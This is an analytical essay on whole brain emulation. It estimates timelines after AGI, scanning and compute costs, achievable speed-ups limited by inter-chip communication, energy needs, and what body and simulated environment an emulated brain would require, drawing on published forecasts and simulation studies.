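- A living mouse learns and forgets at its own pace.

Better algorithms can't make neurons mature faster, but AI might avoid some of the waiting by simulating the molecules in a synapse instead of growing neurons. The memo on the AI transition estimates that simulating how a neuron changes currently costs $20,000 to $2 million, compared with $30 to $100 for a laboratory measurement. Each simulation might replace 10 to 100 experiments, because it records every molecule at every step, while a laboratory measurement destroys the cell and captures only one moment. Better algorithms could also make simulations much cheaper.

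### From AGI to an emulation

The same memo sets out how long a human emulation would take after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work.

| Stage | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Derive the update rules, by which neurons and synapses change | 3 to 12 months | Two to four batches of lab-grown neurons, one after another |
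| Validate on mice | 2 to 4 months | Scanning and emulating at least one mouse, then comparing behaviour |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Preparing, imaging and reconstructing the tissue |

The stages mostly have to follow one another. Researchers can't learn much from a mouse emulation until they have some update rules to put in it, and they would want the mouse emulation to work before they destroyed a human brain. The memo's very optimistic total is about six months, but it could easily take more than 12. The stages in the table add up to between 7 and 20 months, and the memo's summary gives a longer timeline, with emulation possible "several years after AGI". Many of the memo's figures are rough calculations made with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so a difference of a month or two means little.

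The memo's timeline may also start later than the word AGI suggests, because it assumes that *superintelligent* AI has already removed every non-physical bottleneck. AI that only matched good human scientists would presumably take longer to design the experiments and interpret the results.

The six-month version requires everything to work the first time. Suppose the rules take six months to derive and the first mouse shows they are wrong. A new batch of neurons takes three months, a second mouse reveals that the scan missed an important protein, and a third mouse succeeds. With two months for each mouse and three for the human scan, the total is 18 months.

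Some mistakes would take even longer to notice. Observing how a mouse's memories change over six months takes six months. The scanned mouse is dead by then, so researchers can compare its emulation only with other mice. An error in the slower update rules could therefore pass a two-month test and first show up in the emulated human. According to the memo, a cautious project might work through intermediate species such as monkeys, which would add time.

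The optimistic path also assumes spending around $10 billion, mainly to scan the human brain quickly. By the memo's estimate, the scan would take 16,000 microscope-years, provided engineers can combine the best available tissue preparation with much faster optics from another system. Imaging the brain in three months would then take 64,000 microscopes, with parts costing $3.2 billion to $6.4 billion. If the whole stage has to fit into two months and the chemistry takes one of them, the parts alone would cost $10 billion to $19 billion. Finding the update rules could also be expensive. A million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, and nobody knows how many are needed.

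So $10 billion may well be too low, but money is probably not the main obstacle, since companies already spend hundreds of billions on AI. Timing looks harder, because having tens of thousands of microscopes ready when the mouse tests succeed would mean ordering them before those tests had shown what the microscopes need to detect.

### A better way to scan

The memo also assumes that even a superintelligence probably wouldn't find a fundamentally better scanning method, since any method has to extract petabytes of fine detail from 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue. If any of the memo's assumptions turns out to be wrong because of AI, I expect it to be this one.

 

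Published estimates of how long it would take to image a human brain with X-rays vary widely. According to the memo's calculation, one X-ray technique would need millions of years at the speeds demonstrated so far. The 2023 dialogue gives an estimate of about 3,000 years for a single beamline at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays, which penetrate deep into tissue. That estimate assumes a tenfold improvement. The dialogue also includes an estimate of about one year.

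At the middle estimate, 300 beamlines could scan a brain in ten years for $3 billion, compared with $120 billion for the light microscopes in the same dialogue. Finishing in three months would take 12,000 beamlines and also cost $120 billion. X-rays can't distinguish many different proteins either, so the method works only if researchers can infer the proteins from the shapes of cells and synapses.

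A faster scanner would not shorten the path by much. Even if the human scan took no time, the other two stages would take 5 to 16 months. A method that could record synapses changing in a living brain would save far more time, because it would show the update rules directly. But such a method faces the strongest physical objections, since no known signal could carry that much data out of a brain without damaging it.

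### How much faster science could get

Schons thinks AI probably doesn't make his dates too conservative. He expects extraordinary gains in some places but doubts that they will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Much of the craft takes years at the bench to learn, the equipment is expensive, and work on human brain tissue raises ethical problems. New findings could also enlarge the job, for example if an accurate model turned out to need hundreds of molecular labels.

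If 12 years of a 20-year programme are spent waiting for experiments, AI that did everything else instantly would still leave 12 years. But a better researcher might shorten the wait by running more experiments in parallel or inventing a technique that makes some of them unnecessary.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He thinks a small number of discoveries, often new tools for measuring or altering living things, drive most of that progress. The same few people tend to make them, often years after they became possible, which suggests that talent is scarcer than laboratory time. He therefore thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times faster. He is very sceptical that it could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments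 and hardware take a minimum amount of time.

A tenfold speed-up would cut the wait until the surveyed neuroscientists' median date of 2125 from 99 years to about ten, and the wait until Sandberg's 2064 from 38 years to about four. Amodei expects a century of progress in biology within a decade, but he is more cautious about emulation than the memo is. He thinks technological and societal challenges probably put mind uploading outside the 5-to-10-year window.

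Others expect more from AI. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for years. Amodei does allow for AI that builds better AI, but he predicts diminishing returns. In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* (2021), Holden Karnofsky writes that neuroscience alone gives no good way to estimate when emulation will arrive, but that it could arrive within decades because advanced AI might dramatically speed up science. How much AI could speed up emulation depends largely on whether greater intelligence can replace slow experiments with simulations, since otherwise even a superintelligence would have to wait for neurons to mature.

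### Whether emulation or AGI comes first

Some people, including Robin Hanson in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, used to expect emulation to arrive before any other form of human-level AI. Emulation seemed to need only better scanners, faster computers and good models of cells, whereas programming an AI seemed to require a theory of how intelligence works. Hanson had also asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had moved towards human ability in 20 years. They typically said 5% to 10% of the way, which implied centuries more work. Developers have since made rapid progress by training large neural networks on data, which doesn't require a theory of intelligence either.

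Most AGI forecasts now fall well before the dates given for emulation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed these forecasts early that year for the research organisation RAND. Rodriguez reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median forecast of 2029. A 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten includes a forecast of a 25% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027.

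| Forecast | What arrives | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Some leaders of AI companies, in Sarma and colleagues | AGI | About 2027 to 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2029 |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing power | AGI | 2030s |
| Survey of AI researchers | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Schons | Generic human emulation | Late 2040s, plus up to 50 years |
| Sandberg | Human emulation | 2064 |
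| Metaculus | Human emulation | 2073 |
| Surveyed neuroscientists | Human emulation | 2125 |

Only the latest AGI date in the table comes close to the earliest emulation date. That AGI date is also the most out of date, since it comes from a 2023 survey of researchers, whose median was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. If AGI arrives in 2032, the memo's one-to-two-year path would produce a human emulation by about 2034, while Amodei's view would put it after 2042. The memo's date is about 30 years before Sandberg's median of 2064, but it assumes that somebody wants an emulation enough to pay for it. Amodei sets no latest date, so his view is compatible with Sandberg's median or a later date.

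A long pause in AI development could let whole brain emulation arrive before AGI, but emulation researchers would then have to work without AGI's help. Even if Schons's optimistic date is right, the pause would have to last from around 2030 until at least the late 2040s. If a pause has the same chance of collapsing each month, the chance that it survives for a time T is e^(−T/L), where L is its average length. The average length would have to be about 29 years for a pause to have an even chance of lasting 20 years.

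The memo considers a pause that begins after AGI, when existing systems could still help with emulation but nobody is allowed to build stronger ones. Emulation would then need about 12 months. A pause with an average length of one year would have a 37% chance of lasting those 12 months, and one with an average length of three years would have a 72% chance. Emulation would still come after AGI but might come before much more powerful AI. The memo gives only a 10% chance that the geopolitical situation would permit such a pause, even if emulations proved useful for safety.

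Much larger funding is the other possibility. Fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation, and the memo estimates their funding at the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Even an extra billion would take years to turn into trained staff and working laboratories, so according to the memo it would have basically no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away. Spending on the scale of AI investment could bring emulation forward by more. In the 2023 dialogue, davidad thought a plan costing around $500 billion over 15 years might produce human uploads before 2040. That is still later than most of the AGI forecasts, and the uploads might be unable to form new memories.

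Funding emulation could also make AGI arrive sooner. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers would learn enough from the brain to improve AI long before they could emulate one. The memo argues that this effect is tiny, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI, and estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would speed up AGI by about a day. That estimate offers little reassurance about a programme large enough to achieve emulation before AGI, which would cost thousands of times more.

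## How fast an emulated brain could run

An emulation's speed-up is the number of seconds of brain time it simulates per second of clock time. At a speed-up of 1 it runs in real time. At 10, an emulated person lives through ten days between one midnight and the next, and at 0.1 they need ten days to live through one. (Engineers often quote the inverse, the "real-time factor", so in their papers a smaller number means a faster machine.)

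Running a mind faster is different from making more copies of it or improving it. Suppose Anna needs three years to write a thesis. At a speed-up of 1,000, her emulation would finish in about 26 hours. A thousand copies of her running at normal speed would use as much computing in those 26 hours but wouldn't finish the thesis, because later chapters depend on earlier ones. The two arrangements would be equally good for marking a thousand exam papers. Neither would give Anna an idea that was beyond her. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats speed, numbers and quality as three separate ways for a mind to outdo humans.

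### The case for very fast minds

Bostrom points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor completes about two billion cycles, ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to about 120 metres a second, and light travels more than two million times faster. He describes how an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a human brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times faster, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

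Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, expects a typical emulation to run about a thousand times as fast as a human, and thinks a million times may be possible. He reasons that if a program could compute a neuron's firing in 10,000 cycles of the fastest known circuits, the emulation would run a million times as fast as a brain.

The comparison of signal speeds leaves out distance. A brain is about 15 centimetres across, so a signal moving at 100 metres a second crosses it in 1.5 milliseconds. Light in optical fibre travels two million times faster, but a data centre might be 100 metres across. Light would cross it in half a microsecond, only 3,000 times faster than the signal crosses the brain.

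An emulation with a speed-up of N has to get its signals across the machine in 1.5/N milliseconds. That allows a machine 300 metres wide at a speed-up of 1,000, 30 metres at 10,000, and 30 centimetres at a million. Hanson's typical emulation could therefore fill a large building, but his fastest would have to fit into something not much bigger than a head. (Most nerve fibres are slower than 100 metres a second, which relaxes the limit somewhat, while every switch along the route tightens it.)

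### Sharing a chip among millions of neurons

A worse problem with comparing firing rates is that a brain's 86 billion neurons all work at once, while one chip in an emulation has to work through millions of neurons. The chip also needs data on which neurons on other chips have fired.

The five-compartment model described earlier advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds (100 microseconds). A computer must finish each step within 100 microseconds to run the model in real time, and within 100/N microseconds to run it N times faster.

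Take 20,000 H100 chips, near the middle of the range for one emulation. Each has to handle 4.3 million neurons, at 345 operations per neuron per step. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 can do about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the neurons' arithmetic takes

(4.3 × 10⁶ × 345) / (1.3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 11 microseconds per step.

| Speed-up | Time for each step | Time left after the neurons' arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
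| 1 | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | none |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | none |

On these figures, an emulation could run at five times real time if the chips can update their synapses and exchange signals in the remaining 9 microseconds. With this many chips, the limit is about nine times real time however fast the connections are, even though a processor is ten million times as fast as a neuron.

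Even a fivefold speed-up looks optimistic. If the neurons' voltages need 32-bit precision, the arithmetic takes 22 microseconds and the maximum falls to 4.5 times human speed. Memory sets a similar limit. If neurons fire once a second on average, a full chip has to read and rewrite roughly all its 80 gigabytes of synapses for each second of brain time, or 160 gigabytes of traffic. Scattered reads limit the chip to about 300 to 900 gigabytes a second, enough for a speed-up of about 2 to 6. At three spikes a second, the range drops to between 0.6 and 1.9. An emulation on this hardware would probably run fairly close to human speed.

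### Exchanging signals less often

The calculation also assumes that the chips exchange signals at every step, which is more often than necessary. A spike takes time to travel down a fibre and cross a synapse, so no neuron can affect another sooner than the shortest such delay. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) explains that simulators use this delay to let each chip run independently between exchanges. If the shortest delay were 1 millisecond, the chips would need to exchange spikes only once every ten steps. At five times real time, they would have 200 microseconds for ten steps and one exchange, and the neurons' arithmetic would take 110 microseconds of that.

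This makes communication easier but doesn't reduce the arithmetic, so 20,000 chips still couldn't run the emulation at ten times real time. The shortest delay is also often less than a millisecond. According to *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale multi-area model simulations* (Lober, 2024), signals take milliseconds to travel between areas of the cortex but can take as little as 0.1 milliseconds, a single step, within an area. Engineers could put each area on neighbouring chips, so that only neighbours have to exchange spikes at every step.

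A brain-scale simulator from Sun Yat-sen University in China already takes advantage of the longer delays. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *CerebroSim* that the average message between processors in their model isn't due for about 76 steps. The simulator sends urgent spikes first, then sends others early while the processors are calculating. It also sends spikes only to the processors that need them. Together, these methods made the whole program run 59% to 262% faster than it did with standard communication methods.

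### Adding more chips

An emulation needs at least 20,000 chips to have enough memory, but a project with more money could buy 200,000. Each chip would then handle 430,000 neurons and finish their arithmetic in 1.1 microseconds, which would allow a speed-up of about 90 if communication took no time.

Communication does take time, and it gets worse as the machine grows. Zenke and Gerstner (2014), in *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers*, describe the run time on n processors with a simple formula:

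T = α/n + β⌈log₂ n⌉ + γ(n − 1)/n

The first term is the time spent on the calculation, which the processors share. The others are the time spent passing spikes between processors. β is the time each round of messages takes, and γ depends on how much data there is to send. Past a certain point, adding processors makes the simulation slower. If a step takes 1,000 microseconds on one processor, each round of messages takes 1 microsecond, and γ is negligible, then 512 processors finish the step in 11 microseconds, 1,024 take just as long, and 8,192 take 13.

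Zenke and Gerstner tested networks of several thousand neurons and had difficulty running them much beyond ten times real time on ordinary computers. They concluded that going substantially faster than real time would take special hardware. Twelve years later, *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks* (Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel, 2026) still names communication among all the processors as the bottleneck for large simulations.

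Adding processors can make a brain simulation faster, but the gains eventually shrink. When Feng and colleagues ran their whole-brain model on four times as many computing nodes, it went about 3.8 times faster, close to the ideal of four. A model of half a brain sped up nearly as well up to 9,216 nodes, but doubling that number made it only about 1.5 times faster, because the nodes no longer had enough calculation to do while they exchanged data.

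At 100 times real time, each simulation step lasts 1 microsecond. On Feng and colleagues' supercomputer, a message takes slightly longer than that to make a single hop through the network. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) gives delays of 5 microseconds for an older type of network and 0.5 microseconds for a modern one. Running at a few tens of times real time therefore seems conceivable for a very large cluster with a clever layout, but running at a thousand times real time would need a different kind of machine.

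### Measured speeds at the scale of a human brain

The Fudan University simulation of 86 billion neurons is the usual reference point, and people generally quote its speed as 1/120 of real time. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) reports three speeds, depending on how often the neurons fire. One second of brain time took 65 seconds at an average of 7 spikes per second, 78.8 seconds at 15, and 118.8 seconds at 30. The lowest firing rate is closest to the cortex's own, so 1/65 is the fairer figure.

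In other ways the simulation was less demanding. Besides its rough wiring and missing synapses, it used simple point neurons and couldn't learn. It also advanced in steps of one millisecond, ten times longer than those in the calculation above. Lu and colleagues left out the delays between neurons too, although this removed the spare time that Feng and colleagues use to send spikes early.

Each of those steps took about 65 milliseconds on 14,012 graphics processors. Each processor simulated about six million neurons on average, and the arithmetic for neurons this simple should take well under a millisecond, so nearly all the time must have been spent fetching data and passing spikes. The processors were older than H100s and had only 16 gigabytes of memory each, but the result still shows the risk of predicting an emulation's speed from arithmetic alone.

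Feng and colleagues' model is larger, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. To save memory, the program regenerates its synapses from a formula instead of storing them, much as Izhikevich's did. This works because the wiring is random within limits set by brain scans and the synapses never change. An emulation of a particular person couldn't do this, because its synapses would have to match that person's and change with learning. Feng and colleagues report about 49 minutes of computing but not how much brain time it covered, so the speed-up is unknown.

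### Small circuits that beat real time

Much smaller models already run faster than real time. The standard test is a model of the circuit beneath one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. When it appeared in 2014, simulating one second of brain time took several minutes. Senk and colleagues reviewed efforts to speed it up, and Schöfmann and colleagues set the latest record in the table.

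| Year | Hardware | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cluster of 12 ordinary computing nodes | 0.4 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, a machine built for spiking networks | 1 |
| 2022 | Two ordinary computing nodes | 1.9 |
| 2022 | IBM machine using 345 reprogrammable chips | 4 |
| 2023 | One consumer graphics card | 3.7 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, a cluster of 35 reprogrammable chips | 20 |
| 2026 | Four AI chips made by Graphcore | 22.7 |

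Graphcore's chips suit this work because each of their 1,472 cores has its own fast memory beside it, so no core waits for data from a distant memory chip. At 22.7 times real time, a step takes 4.4 microseconds. Delivering spikes to synapses takes the largest share of that time, and solving the neurons' equations takes the smallest. Each core runs six threads, or streams of work. In each step, a thread has about 2.7 active synapses to process on average, but the busiest has around 18, and all the others have to wait for it.

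This result wouldn't scale up to a human brain, and the same experiment shows why. When Schöfmann and colleagues used eight chips instead of four, the speed-up fell to 15.6 because the signals had further to go. A human brain has more than half a million times as many synapses as the test circuit, and holding them in the same kind of memory would take over two million of these chips. Senk and colleagues report that a model joining 32 such circuits, one for each area of a macaque monkey's visual system, still runs far below real time.

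The test circuit also has fixed synapses, and adding learning would slow the simulation. The researchers have good reason to want more speed, since learning takes hours or days of brain time, and simulating one day at 22.7 times real time takes about an hour. They are aiming for 100 times real time, which Senk and colleagues think purpose-built digital hardware could reach with newer chip technology. Graphics processors are also limited by the time they take to start each piece of work, which is at least 2.5 microseconds. One leading program starts four pieces per step, and this delay alone limits it to about ten times real time.

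Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) simulated a network with the wiring of an entire fly brain on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, as described in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*. It ran orders of magnitude faster than simulations on conventional hardware, and the advantage grew when fewer neurons were active.

### A circuit for every neuron

BrainScaleS, a system developed at Heidelberg University, has already run model neurons 10,000 times faster than biological ones, the same speed-up as in Bostrom's example. Each neuron has its own analogue circuit, in which a real voltage rises and leaks away as it would in the cell, only much faster, so the system doesn't have to calculate the voltage step by step. All the circuits run at the same time, as neurons do.

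The argument for great speed depends on machines of this kind, and this one shows that the argument is sound within its limits. The difficulty is size, because so far only a reduced version of the cortical test circuit fits on the system. Schöfmann and colleagues note that a chip from the newer BrainScaleS-2 has room for 131,072 synapses, so the full circuit would need over 2,000 chips. At that density, a human brain would need about 1.3 billion chips, all within about 30 metres of one another for signals to arrive on time at a speed-up of 10,000.

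Analogue circuits are also less flexible, because the designers' neuron equations are built into the hardware. If neuroscientists later found that an emulation needed an extra kind of ion channel, engineers might have to redesign the chip, whereas a programmer could quickly add the channel to ordinary software.

### Energy

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them need about 14 megawatts, or 700,000 times as much as a brain. If engineers got more speed by adding chips, the power would rise at least in proportion. Hanson's typical emulation, which runs a thousand times faster than a human brain, would then need at least 14 gigawatts with today's chips, roughly the output of 14 large nuclear reactors.

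Specialised hardware uses less energy. A common measure is the energy used each time a spike reaches one synapse, which for the cortical test circuit has fallen from about 10 microjoules in 2018 to 13 nanojoules on Graphcore's chips. At that rate, a human brain with neurons firing once a second would need about 2.2 megawatts. Schöfmann and colleagues measured only the chips, so the full system would need more. Senk and colleagues put the brain's own figure between 19 and 760 femtojoules, roughly 17,000 to 680,000 times less than the chips use.

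Physics sets a minimum, known as the Landauer limit. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature that comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The five-compartment model with learning needs about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If each operation erases 100 bits, which is only a rough guess, the minimum power is about 0.2 watts. Even a speed-up of a thousand would then need no more than 200 watts in principle, so the Landauer limit doesn't rule out fast emulations at this level of detail. It matters more for finer models. At the roadmap's level 6, which tracks small molecules, the minimum is about 3 megawatts in real time and 3 gigawatts at a thousand times that speed.

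Sandberg extrapolated the historical improvement in computers' energy efficiency and found that his projections increasingly approach or pass the Landauer limit after 2050. From then on, either the improvement has to slow or computers have to use reversible operations, which avoid erasing information. Cooling the machine helps little, because going from 300 kelvin to 3 lowers that limit only a hundredfold and refrigeration takes energy.

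### What an hour of thought would cost

For now, the chips cost much more than the electricity. Renting 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour each costs $40,000 an hour, while 14 megawatts of power at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $1,400 an hour. Across the wider range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips, the rental cost is $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

A speed-up lowers the price of each hour the emulated person experiences. An hour of thought costs $40,000 in real time. If the same machine can run at five times real time, the same hour costs $8,000, close to the $7,600 that Metaculus forecasters expect for the first emulation. Both prices are far above the $200 an hour that a professional might charge for the same work.

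Once the chips are fully occupied, running faster requires more chips, and each hour of thought starts to get more expensive again. In Feng and colleagues' half-brain test, the last doubling of the machine raised the cost of each second of brain time by about 30%. On Graphcore's chips, doubling the hardware made the simulation slower. Someone with plenty of chips would therefore usually get more work from running extra copies than from speeding up one, unless the work had to happen in sequence, like Anna's thesis.

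### Surplus computing when emulation arrives

The first emulation's speed depends on which of the required technologies arrives last. In his forecasting model, Sandberg measures this with "overshoot", the number of real-time emulations that $1 million of computing could run on the day emulation becomes possible. He chose $1 million because an emulation could compete economically with a human at roughly that price.

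If hardware arrives last, there is no surplus computing power. Scientists already have the scan and know how to turn it into a model, so they start as soon as a project can afford a big enough computer. Since the budgets in Sandberg's model run from $1 million to $1 billion, $1 million at that point buys enough computing power for between a thousandth of an emulation and one emulation. A project could start even earlier by running the emulation slower than real time, so the first emulated person might well think more slowly than everyone around them. Later emulations would gradually get faster as computers improved.

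If neuroscience or scanning arrives last, computers will have become cheaper by then. In the most typical of these runs, $1 million buys up to about a thousand emulations at once. But in a quarter of the runs the number reaches several billion, and in a tenth it reaches 10¹⁶. These extremes occur when the brain is simpler than expected and the breakthrough comes very late. Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take them.

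In a more modest example based on the H100 estimate, 20,000 chips at $30,000 each cost $600 million. If the price of equivalent hardware falls tenfold every 6.4 years, the slower of the roadmap's two trends, it will be about $34 million in 2034. If neuroscientists work out how to make an emulation that year, only a few wealthy organisations will run one. If they take until 2064, the hardware will cost about $700, and $1 million will buy enough for around 1,400 emulations. Prices may well not fall that far, particularly for memory, but a delay of decades would leave a large surplus even if they fell much more slowly.

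Surplus computing power is easier to use for running more copies than for running one emulation faster. Fourteen hundred emulations can run on separate machines that hardly need to communicate, whereas one emulation running 1,400 times faster would have to finish each step, including the exchange of signals, in 0.07 microseconds. Sandberg accordingly says that very fast emulations are possible only up to the limits of running a brain in parallel. A late breakthrough would therefore bring large numbers of emulations immediately, but their speed would depend on how far engineers had also shortened hardware delays.

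If five compartments per neuron are enough, neuroscience is now the limiting factor, because a billion-dollar project could probably already buy the computer. Each year that the science takes would then add to the surplus of computing power. If an emulation also has to track small molecules, hardware could still be the last requirement met, and the first emulated human would probably be slow, expensive and the only one running.

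## What an emulated brain needs from a body and a surrounding world

An emulated brain needs a source of input and something to control. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's assumption of brain-centredness, a model needs only the brain and "some parts of the body", which could mean a little or a lot. To find out how much of the body is needed, it helps to consider what an emulation would lose without each of the signals that pass between a brain and its body.

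### What passes between brain and body

An emulation needs eyes it can aim. In an interview with Gizmodo, Sandberg points out that people see by moving their eyes, which jump from object to object, so patterns projected straight onto the visual cortex wouldn't match how anyone experiences the world. Other parts of the sensory system are easier to imitate. For example, the outer ear alters sounds slightly depending on their direction, and software can do the same without modelling an ear.

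An emulation with no senses would probably deteriorate quickly. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 1966 study in which sensory or motor deprivation seemed to cause intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. That is a single old study, but Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, similarly expected that an emulation with no connection to the world would probably go crazy or attempt suicide. He thought even very crude eyes and fingers might be enough to make its life worth living.

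People can lose nearly all of the brain's output to the muscles and still be themselves. Locked-in syndrome, which usually follows a brainstem stroke, paralyses almost every muscle except those that move the eyes, but leaves the person awake and thinking. The French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir while locked in by blinking one eyelid. An emulation with a single working output could presumably communicate too, though very slowly.

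Sensors in the muscles and tendons signal where the limbs are, and the inner ear provides the sense of balance. Without these signals, an emulation could move its arm but would have to look to know where the arm was. Ian Waterman, a British man, had this problem after an illness took away his sense of touch and limb position below the neck. He learned to walk again by watching his legs.

Signals from the heart and gut contribute to emotion. According to the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, the brain recognizes its own feelings from the state of the body, and these feelings can steer decisions. Sandberg gives the example of butterflies in the stomach, which signal nervousness to the rest of the mind. An emulation without such sensations might still avoid danger, but being scared would feel different. Some of the evidence that the body affects emotion is shaky. In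 a 1988 experiment cited by Gizmodo, people who held a pen between their teeth, forcing a smile, reacted more happily to funny material. When 17 laboratories repeated the experiment in 2016, they found no such effect.

Blood chemistry affects the brain more directly. Hormones drive hunger and sexual desire, and a build-up of adenosine makes people tired. Adrenaline improves memory, apparently in part by raising blood glucose. If a simulated body kept glucose steady, an emulated woman who narrowly avoided a virtual car might remember the incident less well than she would have in her biological body, even if the model of her brain had no faults.

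The spinal cord handles reflexes, and its circuits for standing and walking can learn, so scanning only the brain would lose some of a person's learned control over their body. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the emulated brain might adapt to a generic spinal cord, but this could take months of the emulation's own time, as rehabilitation does, and its body would be essentially paralysed until then. They note that people with spinal injuries don't lose their identity. Still, it seems simpler to scan the cord as well, since it weighs 2.5% as much as the brain and has only about 13.5 million neurons. The retina and the clusters of neurons that help run the internal organs raise the same problem, and researchers could scan those too.

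Some control of movement doesn't involve neurons. *Not so fast* (2018), a news report on research by Heather More and colleagues at Simon Fraser University, says that reflexes are relatively slow in mammals from shrews to elephants. The researchers suspect that small animals cope because their bodies are built in a way that can absorb a disturbance, such as stepping in a hole, before the nervous system responds. A perfect emulation of a shrew's brain and spinal cord might therefore stumble if its simulated legs had the wrong springiness.

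People can live without many of the signals between brain and body, but each human case removes only some of them. A person with locked-in syndrome usually still sees, hears and feels. Someone with a severed spinal cord still has hormones, and nerves that bypass the cord still carry signals from the heart and gut. A brain emulation with no body would lose all these signals at once, and no patient has survived such a loss to describe it. The human cases are good evidence that an emulation could manage with crude substitutes for parts of a body, but they provide no evidence that it could manage without a body.

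### Adequate and convincing

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish adequate bodies and environments from convincing ones. An adequate body gives the emulation enough of the right kind of information to function and act, while a convincing one feels nearly or exactly like the original. An adequate environment lets researchers interact with the emulation and evaluate it, while a convincing one is hard or impossible for the emulation to tell from reality.

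They say that the basic success criteria don't require a convincing environment. They don't assign a standard to each level, but the definitions suggest something like this:

| Success level | Body and environment it seems to need |
|---|---|
| 3: basic brain activity | Only enough input to keep activity normal for a short time |
| 4: full human behaviour and learning | Adequate, with a body that can do everything people ordinarily do |
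| 5: one person's memories and skills | Adequate for memories; closer to the original body for physical skills |
| 6a: a social role | Depends on the role: text for a novelist, skilled hands for a surgeon |
| 6b: the same kind of experience | Perhaps convincing, since the criterion concerns how things feel |

Zanichelli and colleagues present both sides of the argument about level 5. Motor skills adapt to the length, weight and strength of a person's limbs, partly through changes in the spinal cord, so a violinist might lose her technique in a body with shorter fingers. Hormones and metabolites also affect a person's usual temperament. On the other side, people lose limbs and organs, or rely on cochlear implants to hear, without losing their core memories or becoming somebody else. On this view, the brain stores a person's lasting traits, and the rest of the body mostly contributes temporary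 states.

Both arguments seem right, because they concern different things. The violinist in a generic body would remember her teachers and her repertoire but play badly until she had practised. She would probably still meet the standard of level 5, which requires most of the memories and skills.

An unfamiliar body would take practice. Sandberg thinks that a virtual body with no momentum would move too quickly to control, and that controlling an extra pair of arms would require new cortex and a fair bit of training. He guesses that new emulations will spend an inordinate amount of time adjusting their bodies.

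A convincing world may matter most for the welfare of the emulated person, who could perhaps adapt to a merely adequate environment but would probably find it confining. The physics doesn't have to be perfect to convince people. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which people failed to notice a 20% change in an object's length when they weren't paying direct attention to it, and changes of up to 3% even when they were.

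### What the body and the world cost to compute

The roadmap bases its estimate of the computing power needed for a detailed body on a simulation of 30 muscles in the upper limb. One ordinary processor, performing a few billion operations a second, took 240 seconds to compute each frame. A whole body has about 600 muscles, 20 times as many, and Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating it would take on the order of 100 TFLOP/s (10¹⁴ operations a second), though the same method gives about 430 TFLOP/s if the processor performs 3 billion operations a second and the simulation runs at 30 frames a second. Simpler bodies need far less. A model with 200 rigid bones ran on a normal workstation in 2004.

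Vision takes most of the computing power needed for a convincing environment. Realistic lighting would take 518 to 1,037 TFLOP/s at 30 updates a second, by one estimate in the roadmap. That estimate assumes the computer draws the whole picture in full detail, although an eye sees sharply only at the centre of its gaze. Sound in a room two metres across would take up to 16 TFLOP/s, and smell, taste and balance would take much less. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate a total of several hundred TFLOP/s for all the senses.

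The table takes that to mean 500 and compares both costs with those of three brain models.

| What the computer runs | FLOP/s | H100s for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed muscles | 10¹⁴ | 1.5 |
| Convincing environment | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 7.5 |
| Brain with five compartments per neuron, learning, synapses updated on spikes | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 9,000 |
| The same neurons, no learning, every synapse updated at every step | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 209,000 |
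| Brain at the roadmap's level 6 | 10²⁵ | 150 billion |

So nine chips could run the body and the world, which together need a thousandth of the computing that the least demanding of these brain models needs. Realistic touch might raise that share, because it may need around a thousand updates a second. Running the full muscle model that often would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or 2% of what that brain model needs, but this probably won't be necessary, because only the skin in contact with something needs such fast updates.

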